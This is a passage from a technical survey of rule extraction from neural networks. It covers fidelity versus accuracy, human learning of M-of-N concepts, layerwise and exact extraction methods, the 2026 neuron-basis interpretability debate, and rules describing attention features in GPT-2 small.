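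Held-out test examples are usually the best compromise, but there may be too few to reveal rare disagreements. If the rules and the network agree on all of 100 randomly chosen test examples, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to new cases of the same kind as the test examples, so a test set from the first hospital would not have revealed the problem at the second.

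#### How 95% fidelity can hide every error

Even a precise overall figure can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose a network for a two-class task is right on 950 of 1,000 test examples and wrong on 50. Three rule sets could each agree with it on 950 examples:

| Rule set | Agreements where the network is right | Agreements where the network is wrong | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
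| Copies none of the errors | 950 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Copies half of the errors | 925 | 25 | 95% | 95% |
| Copies all of the errors | 900 | 50 | 95% | 90% |

An auditor would learn nothing about where the network fails from the rule set that copies none of its errors. The rule set that copies all of them would show every failure, but it also makes 50 errors that the network does not, so the auditor would still have to check each suspicious case against the network.

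Rare classes cause a similar problem. If a network flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, an empty rule set that never flags anyone also has 95% fidelity. Reporting fidelity separately for each class would reveal this. In 1993, Towell and Shavlik gave separate figures for the network's correct and incorrect answers. This breakdown distinguishes the three rule sets in the table.

### Accurate rules or faithful rules

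Zhou argued that fidelity and accuracy, two of the usual criteria for judging extracted rules, can be incompatible. In 2003, Zhou and two colleagues had published an extraction algorithm that could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, depending on its settings. The 1995 criteria gave no way to decide which setting was better.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict on examples that the network gets wrong, because the rules cannot match both the network's answer and the correct one. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so rules that are more accurate than the network must give a different answer on some examples.

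A simple inequality shows how large the conflict can be. The rules and the network can differ in accuracy only because of examples on which they disagree, so on any set of examples

$$|\text{accuracy of rules} - \text{accuracy of network}| \;\le\; 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

Rules that are three percentage points more accurate than their network can therefore have at most 97% fidelity.

Zhou thought researchers had confused two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the aim is an accurate and readable classifier, and the network is only a tool for producing it. Zhou would drop fidelity from the criteria for this goal. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand how a particular network works. Zhou would drop accuracy here, and considered it undesirable for rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot show how the network works.

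Zhou considered an accurate and readable classifier to be the main goal, and therefore advised people to use another learning method if it is more accurate than a neural network on a task.

#### What this means for MofN

Zhou cites Towell and Shavlik's 1993 article among several studies in which the extracted rules were sometimes more accurate than the network. MofN was originally meant to improve a domain theory, and for that purpose such a result is a success, since a better theory should not contain the network's errors.

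For someone trying to understand the network, the same result is a defect. Retraining the biases on the network's own answers instead of the correct classes would suit this purpose better. The extracted rules would still differ somewhat from the network, because MofN averages weights and deletes links.

The best reply to Zhou is that fidelity is useful even to someone who only wants accurate rules. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which may be expensive or slow to obtain, but measuring fidelity only requires running the network on any number of unlabelled examples. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on a certain kind of case, and its rules agree with it on 97% of unlabelled cases of that kind. By the inequality above, the rules' accuracy must be between 92% and 98%. Rules with lower fidelity might be just as accurate, but confirming that would require more labels.

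The two goals also overlap in practice. Craven's reasons for wanting readable models include validation and scientific discovery. A doctor deciding whether to trust a network needs rules that reproduce its mistakes, while a biologist looking for a new pattern in DNA mainly needs rules that are true of DNA. But if the evidence for the pattern is that the network predicts well, the biologist also needs to know that the network uses that pattern.

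The reply shows that Zhou was wrong to exclude fidelity altogether, but it does not refute the main point. When there are enough labelled test examples, high fidelity is no reason to choose a less accurate set of rules as a classifier.

### Do people find M-of-N rules easy?

Counts of rules and antecedents are only substitutes for testing whether people understand the rules. Psychologists have long studied concepts of the M-of-N form, which they call polymorphous. Dennis, Hampton and Lea found in 1973 that such concepts were harder for people to learn than conjunctive ones ("large and square") or disjunctive ones ("black or triangular"). *A dimensional summation account of polymorphous category learning* (Wills, Ellett and colleagues, 2020) also cites a 2006 study in which people learning a concept with five features needed an average of 440 trials to reach 85% accuracy.

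One reason for the difficulty is that no single feature reliably predicts membership. In a 3-of-5 concept, an example with a given feature belongs to the category if at least two of the other four are also present. This is true of 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of the 16 possible combinations of those four, so a learner who relies on one feature is right only 69% of the time. Most members are also borderline, since 10 of the category's 16 members have exactly three features.

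Lea, Wills and Ryan (2006), in *Why are artificial polymorphous concepts so hard for birds to learn?*, tested several explanations on 31 chickens. Unreliable feedback about single features and the need to attend to many features at once were together enough to explain all of the difficulty. If the same is true of people, an extracted rule removes part of the difficulty by stating which features count, but the reader still has to attend to several features at once.

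#### Learning the features before the concept

Wills and colleagues studied people in a situation somewhat closer to that of someone reading a rule. The pictures they used varied in five features, such as stripe direction and background colour. A picture belonged to category A if at least three of its five features were typical of A. One group first learned which category each feature indicated, seeing one feature at a time with consistent feedback. A control group received the same amount of training, but on complete pictures. Both groups then classified complete pictures.

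The table compares the group that had learned single features with the control group. The number of participants includes people in other conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Difference in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +18 | +1.8 seconds |
| 2 | 60 | +12 | +2.0 seconds |
| 3 | 100 | +18 | +1.8 seconds |
| 4 | 82 | +13 | +2.2 seconds |
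| 5 | 80 | +11 | +1.3 seconds |

Knowing the features made people more accurate but slower. In the second experiment, some participants learned the features, and then the experimenters secretly reversed the meaning of three of them. These participants also took longer to answer than the control group but were 19 points less accurate, so the benefit came from knowing the features and not just from answering more carefully. In the third experiment, single-feature training gave no benefit when the feedback was correct only 11 times in 16, which is how often a single feature predicts the 3-of-5 concept.

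In the fifth experiment, some participants also had to count the even numbers in a stream of spoken numbers while classifying the pictures. The advantage of knowing the features then fell to less than one point. Wills and colleagues concluded that people classify such pictures by deliberately counting features, but acknowledged that the effortful process might not be counting.

The researchers expected the counting rule to be easy to apply because it resembles a majority vote. That is encouraging for M-of-N rules, but the experiments did not test written rules or compare them with equivalent conjunctive rules. The participants were all undergraduates, and the 3-of-5 concept is a simple case in which every feature has the same importance. MofN's rules for promoters included weights, penalties and exclusions, which make counting harder. Still, the experiments suggest that even a short M-of-N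 rule takes time and attention to use, which the number of rules does not measure.

### Testing people on extracted trees

Confalonieri and colleagues tested people on decision trees extracted from neural networks. They compared Trepan with their own version, Trepan Reloaded, which uses an ontology (a formal description of the concepts in a domain and how they relate). They hypothesised that people understand general concepts more easily than specialised ones.

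Trepan Reloaded multiplies the usual score for splitting on a feature by $\log c / \log t$, where $c$ is the number of concepts that the feature's concept covers in the ontology and $t$ is the total number of concepts. In the paper's example ontology of 13 concepts, a feature whose concept covers two keeps about 27% of its score. A feature missing from the ontology scores zero.

The researchers extracted 12 trees, one for each combination of the two methods, three sizes and two tasks (loan applications and heart disease). The 63 volunteers each saw trees for one task. They classified cases, judged whether statements about the tree were true, compared pairs of trees, and looked for actions that would change a decision.

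When people classified cases and judged statements, more complex trees led to more mistakes, slower correct answers and lower understandability ratings. This supports using size as a rough measure of comprehensibility. But people also made fewer mistakes and answered faster with trees from Trepan Reloaded, even after the statistical analysis controlled for complexity, so the choice of features mattered as well as the size of the tree.

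The average fidelity of the two methods was similar:

| Task | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Heart disease | 89.2% | 88.2% |

Trees with similar fidelity can explain the network's decisions differently. For loans, Trepan Reloaded could not use credit history or education, because the ontology did not include them. Confalonieri and colleagues print one of its small trees, which tests gender first. If the network relied on credit history, that tree would be easier to read but would misrepresent how the network makes decisions. Fidelity measures only how often the tree's answers match the network's, so it cannot reveal this kind of mistake unless the mistake also changes the tree's answers.

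The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. They were unusually well educated, with 28 holding doctorates, and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. The experiment did not measure the effect of M-of-N tests, so its results do not show whether people find them easier than several simple tests.

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), a study of image classifiers, reports that participants found decision trees more interpretable than linear explanations, which add up weighted contributions. This gives some support to the last step of MofN, which removes weights from rules where it can. The support is indirect because the explanations concerned visual concepts and the alternative was a decision tree, not an M-of-N rule.

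### Learning a checklist without a network

If people can use M-of-N rules, a program could learn them directly from data without training a network first. Zhang, Morris, Ustun and Ghassemi took this approach in 2021 with predictive checklists for medicine. Such a checklist might classify a patient as high-risk if at least two of four listed conditions are present.

For a small number of conditions, a program could simply try every possible checklist. A set of $N$ conditions allows $N$ different thresholds, so with $n$ available conditions and no negations the number of M-of-N rules is

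$$\sum_{N=1}^{n} N\binom{n}{N} = n\,2^{n-1}$$

There are 5,120 candidate checklists for ten conditions and about 10.5 million for twenty. If the user limits the checklist to five conditions, the number for twenty falls to 100,720. The program can test each candidate on the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. With many more conditions, it needs a more efficient search.

Learning a checklist directly gives the user control over its size, whereas the surviving weight clusters determine the length of MofN's rules. It also removes the question of fidelity, because the checklist makes the decisions. For Zhou's principal goal, the natural test of extraction is therefore whether extracted rules are more accurate than the best directly learned rules of the same size. NEITHER's results on promoters had already suggested that the network might be unnecessary.

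Extraction can still help if the network has learned something that direct methods miss. Trepan's results suggest this, since it did better than a direct learner of M-of-N trees on most of Craven's tasks. Duch recommends using a black-box classifier as an oracle, as Trepan does, when the classifier works well and the user needs a description in rules.

A directly learned checklist also cannot explain a network that is already in use. If a bank rejects a loan application based on a network's output, a separate checklist may predict defaults just as well as the network, but the applicant cannot use it to find out why the network produced that output.

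## Deep networks, 2017 to 2026

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, reports that most rule-extraction methods suit shallow networks, which have only one or two hidden layers. Many of the papers date from the 1990s. Interest then faded but returned when people wanted explanations for deep networks, which have more hidden layers.

Extra layers complicate unit-by-unit extraction because the rules form chains. A rule for a unit in the fourth layer refers to units in the third, whose own rules refer to units in the second, and so on. If every rule has ten antecedents, tracing one conclusion back through four layers can involve 10,000 conditions.

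### M-of-N rules for one layer at a time

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, avoided the chains by explaining each layer only in terms of the layer before it. They used M-of-N rules, which they thought the field had forgotten. In 2017 they had already extracted such rules from restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with one visible and one hidden layer whose units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filters all over the picture, have units with continuous activations. The method therefore has to decide what counts as "on":

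1. Run a set of examples through the network. For the unit to be explained, choose the cut-off that gives the most information about the network's final answer. The unit counts as on when its activation is above the cut-off.
2. For each input to that unit, choose the cut-off that gives the most information about whether the unit is on. This turns each input into a literal. Negate it if its weight is negative.
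3. Sort the literals by the size of their weights. For every N, take the first N literals and form a rule with every possible M.
4. Score each rule on the examples and keep the best one.

Each unit has its own cut-offs for its inputs, so a literal may mean "above 0.2" in one rule and "above 0.5" in another. The user therefore can't combine rules from neighbouring layers without fixing one cut-off per unit.

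Sorting a unit's inputs by the size of their weights greatly reduces the search for the best M-of-N rule. A unit with 128 inputs has about $2 \times 10^{40}$ possible rules even when the signs of the weights are known, but only 8,256 that use the inputs with the largest weights first. Odense and d'Avila Garcez state that the best rule is always among these 8,256 if the inputs can take every combination of values. In real networks the inputs are often correlated, and then a rule outside this set may be better.

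#### Weighing error against complexity

The score of a rule $R$ is

$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\,C(R) \qquad\qquad C(R) = \frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log(\text{largest possible value})}$$

Here $E(R)$ is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, and the user chooses $\beta$. The quantity $M\binom{N}{M}$ is the number of literals in the rule when written out as conjunctive rules. Dividing by the largest value for a unit of that size keeps $C$ between 0 and 1.

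One worked example is a first-layer unit with 25 inputs in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Odense and d'Avila Garcez print the errors as percentages, but the numbers fit the other results only if they are fractions, so the table gives them as fractions. The complexities follow from the formula.

| Rule | Literals when written out | $C$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
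| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
| a single condition | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

Of these three, the 5-of-13 rule has the lowest score when $\beta$ is below about 0.05, the 3-of-4 rule when $\beta$ is between about 0.05 and 0.63, and the single condition when $\beta$ is higher. Most people would probably choose the 3-of-4 rule too, since it drops nine of the 13 conditions and loses less than two percentage points of fidelity.

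The complexity measure penalizes M-of-N rules rather heavily. It counts 1,260 literals for a 5-of-10 rule and only 10 for a 10-of-10 rule, although both rules list the same ten conditions. The logarithm reduces this difference but does not remove it.

The example is also weak because knowing whether the unit is on barely helps predict the network's answer, even though the rules describe the unit well. The unit's cut-off gave an information gain of only 0.015, the highest for any unit that used the same filter. With ten equally common kinds of clothing, that is less than 1% of the uncertainty about the network's answer.

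#### Where simple rules fit

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units, and an output layer with one unit per digit. The first used ReLU units and the second used the hyperbolic tangent. The third was an autoencoder, which learned to reproduce its input before it learned to classify. For each layer, the program used the real activations of the previous layer, so errors in one layer's rules did not carry over into the next.

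In the first two networks, only the output layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. These rules disagreed with the output units on about 1.3% of examples and had an average complexity of 0.087, about that of a 5-of-11 rule. The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspected that its units had many inputs that were too weak to include in a rule but together had a significant effect. Small weights like these also caused most of the errors in Towell and Shavlik's rules, and in this layer no choice of M and N fixed the problem.

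The activation curve mattered as well. Rules for the first three layers could be much simpler in the hyperbolic-tangent network than in the ReLU network at a similar error. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out at both ends, so its units come closer to being on or off. In the autoencoder, the layer of 128 units was easier to describe than in the other two networks, but no rule of any complexity described the output layer accurately. (The abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the networks whose output layer is highly explainable.)

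Odense and d'Avila Garcez then extracted rules from the output layers of networks for two other image sets. The table shows the results with no complexity penalty and with a mild one.

| Images | Complexity, $\beta = 0$ | Fidelity, $\beta = 0$ | Complexity, $\beta = 0.1$ | Fidelity, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.70 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
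| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

For digits, a complexity of 0.70 corresponds roughly to a 45-of-90 rule, and 0.06 to a 4-of-8 rule. Giving up less than one point of fidelity therefore removes most of the conditions.

These fidelity percentages need a baseline because each output unit is usually off. If "on" means roughly that the network chooses that class, a rule that never fires would have about 90% fidelity with ten classes and 97.5% with the 40 people in the face collection. The extracted rules do much better, but 98.7% for digits still means about one disagreement for every eight cases in which the unit is on.

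A weak search is probably not the main reason for the failures in the hidden layers. On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their M-of-N search with CORELS, which finds provably optimal rule lists. At similar complexity, CORELS was better by half a point to about three points. CORELS ran out of memory on a network for the promoter task, where the M-of-N search reached 89% for a hidden layer of 25 units.

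In a preliminary test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez slightly altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them. When they replaced the output layer with complex M-of-N rules, 376 of the images were classified correctly. The rules may be useful for building a more robust classifier, but someone who studied them to find the network's weak points would miss more than a third of these errors.

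In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues extracted conjunctive rules between each pair of neighbouring layers of a deep network and merged them into rules from inputs to outputs. For a network that distinguished two types of breast cancer from the activity of 1,004 genes, their program produced a median of 137 rules with 4.3 conditions each. Fidelity was 88.4%, meaning the rules disagreed with the network on more than one patient in nine, though Shams and colleagues wrote that they closely mimicked it. On a second task, 103 rules had 92.6% fidelity and 92.1% accuracy, compared with 95.7% accuracy for the network.

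### Compiling a unit into a decision diagram

Other researchers gave up short rules to keep exact agreement with the network. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, turned units into decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests. Unlike a decision tree, a decision diagram can reach the same test by several paths, so it does not have to repeat that test on every branch.

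The construction goes through the inputs in a fixed order and keeps track of the sum of the weights so far. Two paths that have reached the same sum at the same input can share the rest of the diagram, because nothing else about the past matters. The five-input unit from the discussion of SUBSET shows how this works. Its weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its bias is 9. Its fourth input has no effect, which leaves five tests:

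| Test | Input | Sum so far | If the input is off | If the input is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 0 | unit off | go to test 2 |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 6 | go to test 3 | go to test 4 |
| 3 | $x_3$ | 6 | unit off | go to test 5 |
| 4 | $x_3$ | 10 | go to test 5 | unit on |
| 5 | $x_5$ | 10 | unit on | unit off |

If $x_1$ is off, the remaining inputs can add at most 8, so the diagram stops at once. Tests 3 and 4 both lead to test 5, because "$x_1$ and $x_3$" and "$x_1$ and $x_2$" both give a sum of 10. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all on, the sum is 14, and $x_5$ cannot bring it down to 9.

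Sharing saves far more in larger units. A 10-of-20 unit needs 184,756 conjunctive rules, but its diagram needs only 10 × 11 = 110 tests, one for each combination of how many inputs have been on so far (0 to 9, since a tenth decides the output) and how many have been off (0 to 10).

For whole-number weights, Shi and colleagues give a bound of $O(nW)$ on the size of the diagram, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the bias. A program can convert real weights to whole numbers by multiplying them by 100, say, and dropping the remaining decimals, but each further digit it keeps makes $W$ ten times larger. Without rounding, the bound is $O(2^{n/2})$, and the general problem is NP-hard.

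Shi and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on single units that told a 0 from a 1 in small black-and-white images. Each unit had 256 inputs, one per pixel. The units were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, the program ran out of memory on all ten units. Two digits were enough for this task, but the diagram is then exact for the rounded unit, not the original.

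#### A diagram to question

Shi and colleagues first replaced the trained network's S-shaped activation curves with step functions, so the assumption that each unit is either on or off held exactly. They then connected the diagrams of the units and compiled the result into one larger diagram, of a more general kind, that described the whole network. A small convolutional network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy became a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

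A diagram of that size is too large for a person to read, but a program can quickly answer questions about it, such as which pixels are enough to guarantee the network's output. For one image of a 0, the smallest such set was three white pixels. With those three fixed, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0.

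This is a conjunctive rule with three antecedents, like those Saito and Nakano looked for in 1988, but it is certain to hold for the whole network. It reveals a fault that the network's accuracy on test images did not.

The diagram also allowed Shi and colleagues to compute how many pixels must change to change the network's answer, averaged over all $2^{256}$ possible images. Two networks for telling the digit 1 from 2 had accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%, but averages of 11.77 and 3.62 pixels. The second network was less robust even though its diagram was smaller, with 203 nodes against 1,298.

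### NN2Rules and full agreement

Decision diagrams need units that are either on or off, but most recent networks use ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extended exact extraction to ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum exceeds a threshold set by its bias, and zero otherwise. The program therefore splits the possible inputs into regions where every unit follows a single formula, and describes each region with a conjunctive rule.

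Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Exactly one colour input and one size input are on at a time, which simplifies the arithmetic. Hidden unit 1 adds 3 if the tomato is red and 1 if it is medium or big, then subtracts 3. Hidden unit 2 adds 1 for each of the same two conditions, then subtracts 1. Each unit outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network classifies the tomato as ripe if the two outputs add up to at least 1.

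| Tomato | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 2 | ripe |
| red, small | 0 | 0 | 0 | not ripe |
| yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | 0 | not ripe |

The rules are "ripe if red and medium" and "ripe if red and big". They agree with the network on every possible tomato.

Lal and Mithal claim that the extracted rules agree with the network on any input. This follows from the construction for ReLU networks with categorical inputs, but not for networks whose hidden units have an S-shaped activation curve, because the program has to treat those units as on or off. Numerical features have to be sorted into ranges before they enter the network.

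The method's drawback is the number of rules it produces. Lal and Mithal tested networks with only two hidden layers, of six and three units, on four datasets. They also tried a shorter list of only the rules that matched at least one training example.

| Dataset | Full list | Shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 rules | 553 rules | 99.2% | 98.2% |
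| Contraception | 2,064 rules | 134 rules | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 rules | 242 rules | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 rules | 163 rules | 94.5% | 53.8% |

A list of 12,802 rules describes nine hidden units exactly but is too long to explain much. It is long partly because the search, as a shortcut, considers the features in a fixed order, which splits some general rules into several narrow ones.

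Lal and Mithal concluded that users could safely prune the lists, but the last column contradicts this for two of the datasets. Removing 38 of the 280 nursery rules lowered overall fidelity by only 1.5 points, but the remaining rules reproduced only about half of the network's errors. A simple version of Trepan reproduced 87.5% of them. Users who want to find a network's mistakes would need the full list or a query-based method.

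### Can a rule name what a unit stands for?

Exact methods reproduce what a unit computes, but a person can understand a rule about units only if the units mean something. Towell and Shavlik named units after concepts in the domain theory. Thrun objected that ordinary networks may spread each concept over many units, and this became the usual view of large language models. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron, the usual name for a unit, "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same unit. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's activations into a larger number of features that are easier to interpret.

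The dispute reopened in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own units gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He examined the language model Qwen3-32B and counted each unit's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its two poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

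Cammarata acknowledges that what counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement. A well-known unit in an early image model responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as a standard example of a unit with unrelated meanings. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Cammarata's explanation that the unit detects a V shape common to both. In a language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Its history connects the three, but it would be hard to name this unit so that a reader could tell when a rule that uses it applies.

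Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each unit and what the unit adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In terms of rules, this is an ordinary case of two rules with the same consequent, "John", although the unit mixes unrelated topics when judged by its inputs.

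*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that descriptions of units are useful. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of units and gave them to a second model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire in a given passage or a random one. Predicting the activation at every word was harder. Replacing a unit's strong activations with predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the unit. The researchers also accept that some units really have several meanings.

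Among the critics, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since someone could name most units and still not know how they work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. These units generally had related meanings, but a rule for the fact would still have to mention many of them.

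#### A name is not enough for an M-of-N rule

Even if nearly every unit has a single meaning, SUBSET and MofN may work poorly, because both also assume that units are either on or off, and MofN works well only if many of a unit's inputs have interchangeable weights. A unit can meet the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose a unit's four inputs are the digits of a binary number, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a step function turns the unit on when the weighted sum exceeds its bias of 10.5. The unit has a single meaning, "the number is above 10", and is strictly on or off. But no two weights are close, so MofN would put each input in its own cluster.

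Recent evidence for the on-or-off assumption is mixed. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of a Qwen model for each piece of text it processed, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most units can therefore count as off most of the time. The experiment kept the strong activations at their exact values, so it does not show that "on" is a single level. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit's contribution as its activation times a fixed list of numbers, so doubling the activation doubles the contribution. A rule that records only whether the unit is on loses this information.

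Even a small share of active units can be a very large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) if the error may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No one would be able to read rules for that many units, even if each unit had a clear name.

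The same study found that some units look more selective than they are. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many blocks of units, called experts. In two such models, this routing accounted for much of the units' apparent selectivity. A full rule for one of these units would need an extra antecedent, "the model sent the token to this expert". The group had not yet checked for this effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

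The findings about jobs and activations are not evidence for or against the third assumption, that weights are interchangeable. SUBSET and MofN would probably also be hard to apply to these language models. Their units receive thousands of continuous numbers instead of a list of true-or-false features, so someone first has to choose the antecedents. In the Qwen models, a unit's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate for the other. SUBSET and MofN both translate a single comparison of a weighted sum with a bias into rules, and that comparison does not describe such a unit.

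### Rules for attention in a language model

Language models of this kind are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary units with attention layers. An attention layer contains several heads. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones and passes on a weighted average of what they contribute. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They did not use single units. The antecedents and consequents of their rules are features from sparse autoencoders, and the rules come in three types:

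| Type | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | a Canadian city, then later "speaks" | makes "English" more likely |
| Absence | "Montreal", then later "speaks" | makes "English" less likely |
| Counting | "games" several times | activates a feature more strongly |

Each rule joins a feature of an earlier token with a feature of the current one. The program picks 100 candidates for the earlier feature and 100 for the current one, then ranks the 10,000 possible pairs, either by the model's weights or by how much each pair affects the output on a small set of examples. The final description of a feature is a list of pairs joined by "or".

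#### Thresholds from competing tokens

Counting rules are the closest relatives of M-of-N rules, and they arise because a head's attention always adds up to 1. Suppose each occurrence of "games" attracts one part of attention, the marker at the beginning of the text attracts four parts, and nothing else attracts any. With $k$ occurrences, "games" receives a share of

$$\frac{k}{k+4}$$

If a feature becomes active when this share exceeds 0.4, two occurrences are not enough (0.33) but three are (0.43). The head then computes "at least 3 of the earlier tokens are 'games'". This is an M-of-N rule whose antecedents are the same test at different positions. Their weights are interchangeable because the head applies the same weights at every position. If a second word has the opposite effect on the feature, the result depends on which of the two words occurs more often.

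Friedman and colleagues found a few counting rules in GPT-2 small, some as early as the first layer. They present these rules as examples and do not measure how common or faithful they are.

Absence rules are much more common, though the paper variously puts them at more than a quarter, more than a third, and a majority of the features. One feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but the word "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses the feature. To check the effect, Friedman and colleagues put suppressing words in front of texts that activated a feature, and the activation fell further with each added copy. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly would easily miss an absence rule. The extra predicate Z in SUBSET similarly recorded that something was cancelling the evidence for a conclusion.

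#### How faithful the attention rules are

Friedman and colleagues judged that around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the fit was worse. A description of one feature is thus about a third as long as the lists SUBSET extracted for a whole DNA network.

The test was also easier than one on ordinary text. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 texts that activated it most strongly and 100 that did not activate it, and used half of each for evaluation. This left out weak activations, which are probably the hardest to predict. The equal numbers also make false alarms look rarer than they would be in ordinary text. Suppose a rule detects 90% of the cases in which a feature is active and fires wrongly in 5% of the others. About 95% of its alarms are correct on a test set with equal numbers of each, but only about 15%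 are correct on ordinary text if the feature is active in 1% of it.
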